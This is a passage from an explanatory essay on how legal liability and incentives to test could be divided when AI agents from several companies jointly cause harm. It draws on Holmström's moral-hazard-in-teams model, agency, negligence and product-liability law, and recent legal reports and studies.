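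The framework helps identify who could act, but it offers little evidence on how well its many suggested controls work between companies, because there are few deployments to study. It also leaves open whether a company would want to pay for them. The buyer, the supplier and the carrier could each have discovered the ambiguity by testing more, but each would have paid for all of its own testing and received only part of the benefit.

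### Why each company tests too little

Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, the members of a team can see their total output but not one another's effort. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) sets out the model in detail.

Take two companies that choose testing efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂. Effort *a* costs a company *a*²/2, so each extra bit of testing costs more than the last. Together they earn *a*₁ + *a*₂ and split it equally. The first company's profit is

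(*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2 − *a*₁²/2.

The company receives half of the revenue that a little more effort adds, and that effort costs it *a*₁ per unit, so it stops at *a*₁ = 0.5. The other company does the same. Together they receive all of the added revenue, so their combined profit is highest when each continues to 1.

| Arrangement | Effort by each | Revenue | Testing costs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
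| Equal split | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Best for both together | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A different split doesn't help. With a 70/30 split, the companies choose 0.7 and 0.3, and the surplus falls to 0.71. The problem also grows with the number of companies. Ten companies that share equally would each choose 0.1 and together produce a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) applies the theory to teams of AI agents and describes Holmström's result as "universal shirking". That phrase is too strong if it suggests that nobody makes any effort, because each company in the two-company example still makes half the effort that would be best.

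Both companies will choose 1 only if each receives everything that its extra testing adds to revenue. The simplest way to arrange this is to pay each company the whole revenue. But the revenue is then 2 and the payments total 4, so someone else must supply the other 2. An outside party could do this and recover its money by charging each company a fixed fee of 1 in advance. Each company would then earn 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, compared with 0.375 under the equal split. The fee doesn't weaken the incentive to test, because it is the same whatever the company does.

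The two companies can't run this scheme by themselves. If one tests less and revenue falls by 0.5, both must receive 0.5 less, a total of 1. Revenue fell by only 0.5, so the other 0.5 has to go to someone outside the team. If one of the companies got it, that company would gain from poor results.

Unfortunately, the outsider now gains when a company cuts its effort. If one company cuts its effort from 1 to 0.5, the outsider makes 0.5 and the company loses only 0.125. The outsider could secretly pay it 0.2 to test less, and both would profit at the other company's expense. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal raised this objection in 1984. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) added that Holmström's solution doesn't generally work when team members dislike risk. A small carrier could easily dislike risk, since one bad outcome might bankrupt it.

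Yu and Pant try to solve the problem with loyalty, which for AI agents could mean an objective that includes the team's welfare. In the example, a company that gave its partner's profit a weight *w* relative to its own would choose an effort of (1 + *w*)/2, so it would make the full effort at *w* = 1. One owner could reasonably set up its agents this way, but separate companies have little reason to. Yu and Pant's real-world evidence comes from contributions to the Apache web server between 1995 and 2023, not from AI agents working for different companies.

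The same logic applies to losses. Suppose testing prevents fires, and the expected damage is 4 − *a*₁ − *a*₂. If each company pays half the damage, each again chooses 0.5. The damage is 3 and the testing costs 0.25, for a total of 3.25. If each company had to pay for all the damage, each would choose 1, and the total would fall to 3. But together the companies would then pay 4 for damage of 2. Giving all 4 to the victims would let them profit from fires, so the extra 2 would have to go to an outside party, such as a public fund.

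A court that can observe testing doesn't need an outside party. It can set the standard at 1 and charge the damage only to a company that falls short. Each company then tests enough to avoid liability, but the victims bear the remaining damage of 2 because neither company was careless. Records of testing are worth keeping alongside logs of what agents did, because they can encourage companies to take care beforehand as well as help investigators afterwards.

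### The legal routes and where they strain

Under **agency law**'s rule of apparent authority, a company must usually honour a deal its agent made if the company gave the other side good reason to think the agent was authorised to make it. Privately changing the agent's spending limit does not release the company from the deal. If a court applied this rule to software, the buyer would probably have to pay the $18,000.

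Responsibility for the fire is harder to assign. Employers answer for harm their employees do in the course of their work, but extending this rule to AI agents requires a principal who authorised the action. Anita Srinivasan, a postgraduate law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, argues that the chain of authorisation breaks when one company's agent picks another company's agent during a task, a combination no person chose. In the purchase, each agent at least has an identifiable company behind it, but it is less clear whether the buyer should answer for a carrier its own agent never dealt with.

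**Negligence** requires a duty of care, a breach of it, damage, and a sufficient causal link between them. Causation in the basic sense is easy to show here, since clearer wording from any of the three agents might have prevented the fire. Breach is harder to show because no agent did anything obviously careless. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that blame could shift towards a company that ran its agents under negligent policies. The shop owner might argue, for example, that the supplier should never have let its agent charge batteries based on an undefined word. This seems more promising than arguing about the agents' intentions, because a court can compare the companies' precautions.

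**Product liability** makes a manufacturer answer for a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes defective design as one of the two main grounds for suing the developers of AI agents. (The other is unjust enrichment, under which a court could take away profits that a developer made unfairly at others' expense.) But each of the three agents may have worked as designed, and the danger may have come only from their combination. The law has rules for products made from other firms' parts, but Srinivasan points out that those rules are based on the assumption that someone chose the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the developer of a coordinating agent had "assembled" a product from agents it had never heard of.

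**Joint and several liability** lets a victim collect all the damages from any one of several defendants at fault. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share. If a jury puts 60% of the fault on the supplier, 30% on the carrier and 10% on the buyer, and the supplier is bankrupt, the victim can collect the full damages from either the carrier or the buyer under joint and several liability, but only 40% from the two combined under proportionate liability.

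| Rule | Most the carrier can owe | Most the buyer can owe | Shop owner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the shop owner from the supplier's bankruptcy by moving that risk to the carrier and the buyer. The carrier could pay $100,000, recover $10,000 from the buyer and nothing from the supplier, and be left bearing $90,000, three times its share. The rule also doesn't solve Holmström's problem, because if all three companies can pay, they normally divide the loss among themselves afterwards, and each bears only part of it.

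People's instinct to blame the AI could also cost victims money. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. At first the jurors could divide fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI.

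Shifting even a little fault to the victim can matter. If a jury assigned 1% of the fault to the shop owner, most US states would reduce his $100,000 by $1,000 at most, but the few that still apply contributory negligence would give him nothing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. That would help a victim when one defendant is bankrupt, but it wouldn't remove any fault the jury had assigned to the victim. Each case in the experiment had only one deployer and one user, and participants decided alone, so the results are weak evidence of how a real jury would divide fault among three companies.

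Companies can divide the risk themselves by contract. The marketplace's terms could make the supplier responsible for charge levels and the carrier for hazard checks, and require both to carry insurance. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract too. In certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault.

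The shop owner signed none of these contracts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that general law governs harm to a third party unless a contract provides for it. A marketplace could in theory act as Holmström's outside party by fining each company the full amount of the damage, compensating the victim and keeping the rest. But it would then profit from fires, so the companies would have good reason to distrust it.

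California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A buyer can still blame its supplier, because that argument doesn't depend on the AI having acted autonomously. Srinivasan notes that the law doesn't settle how several companies should share responsibility.

The EU AI Act divides regulatory duties between deployers and the providers that develop AI systems. Srinivasan argues that this division works poorly when an agent uses another provider's tool during a task, because no company sees the whole chain and a deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. The Act does not set rules on compensation, so the shop owner would still need to sue under national law.

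### The case that existing law is enough

Many lawyers doubt that AI needs its own liability rules. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published a legal statement on unintended harm from AI. The taskforce concluded that contract, negligence, product liability and other established rules can largely deal with such harm (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The statement carries some weight because of who wrote it, but Pinsent Masons (2026) noted that the draft doesn't bind the courts.

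The Taskforce also finds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026). This suggests that the shop owner is more likely to have a claim against the companies that deployed the agents. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version has more on non-delegable duties, which a company keeps even when it passes the work to someone else. If the supplier owed such a duty to people near its batteries, it couldn't avoid liability by blaming the carrier.

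Long before AI, courts also had to divide responsibility among manufacturers, carriers and warehouses that blamed one another. According to *Operational Agency*, American courts can already divide liability by each party's contribution to the harm. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites company law as an encouraging precedent, because a victim can sue a firm without finding the responsible employee. This precedent fits one company's team of agents much better than the purchase. The buyer, supplier and carrier have no common management or assets, so a court can't simply treat them as one firm.

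By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as uncertain whether existing liability rules are adequate, because harm is hard to trace to specific design choices and many parties share responsibility. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm* (2026) reports that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, welcomed the Taskforce's work but said that it needs to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay.

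The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The law has plenty of rules for dividing responsibility once a court knows what each company did. The Taskforce's argument is convincing for harm that can be traced to one business, but *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the Taskforce left open how contracts between companies interact with negligence, agency and employers' liability when several AI agents are involved, as they are in the shop owner's case.

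Srinivasan would start with the evidence by having regulators require a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent. Both requirements seem worthwhile, although the tools for tracing failed runs often identify the wrong step as the cause even when the records are complete. She also suggests several rules for dividing liability, including a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. This would give a victim someone to sue first, but the other companies would have less reason to test their agents unless the developer could recover money from those companies.

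### Do cases with several parties do more harm?

*Designing Accountability into the Agentic Economy* (Matanda, 2026) found no evidence in 214 incidents from a public database that interactions between companies make AI incidents worse. Incidents with several developers, deployers or AI systems had an average severity of 1.17, and those with a single one averaged 1.42. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.897).

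This result is no evidence that cases with several parties do more harm, and only weak evidence that they don't. Matanda, a governance consultant, offers her methods only on request, and her article gives neither the size of each group nor the margin of error. It is unclear whether the test looked for a difference in either direction or only for more harm with several parties. If it looked only for more harm, the usual two-sided p-value would be about 0.2, which is still not significant but is a much less clear sign of no difference.

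A larger problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate interactions between agents. An incident counts as having several parties if, for example, two companies developed one system, even if no agent interacted with another. Matanda acknowledges that the database may not yet include failures that spread from agent to agent. Reid and colleagues add that public databases record harm only once it becomes public, so they miss failures that companies discover and fix internally.

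The same analysis suggests that identifying the companies involved is usually possible. The record named both a developer and a deployer in 89.7% of the incidents. At least one party was unknown in 22.6% of the incidents involving fully autonomous systems, about twice the overall rate. Identifying a company does not establish its fault, however. In the purchase, all three companies are known, but the shop owner still has to prove what each did wrong.
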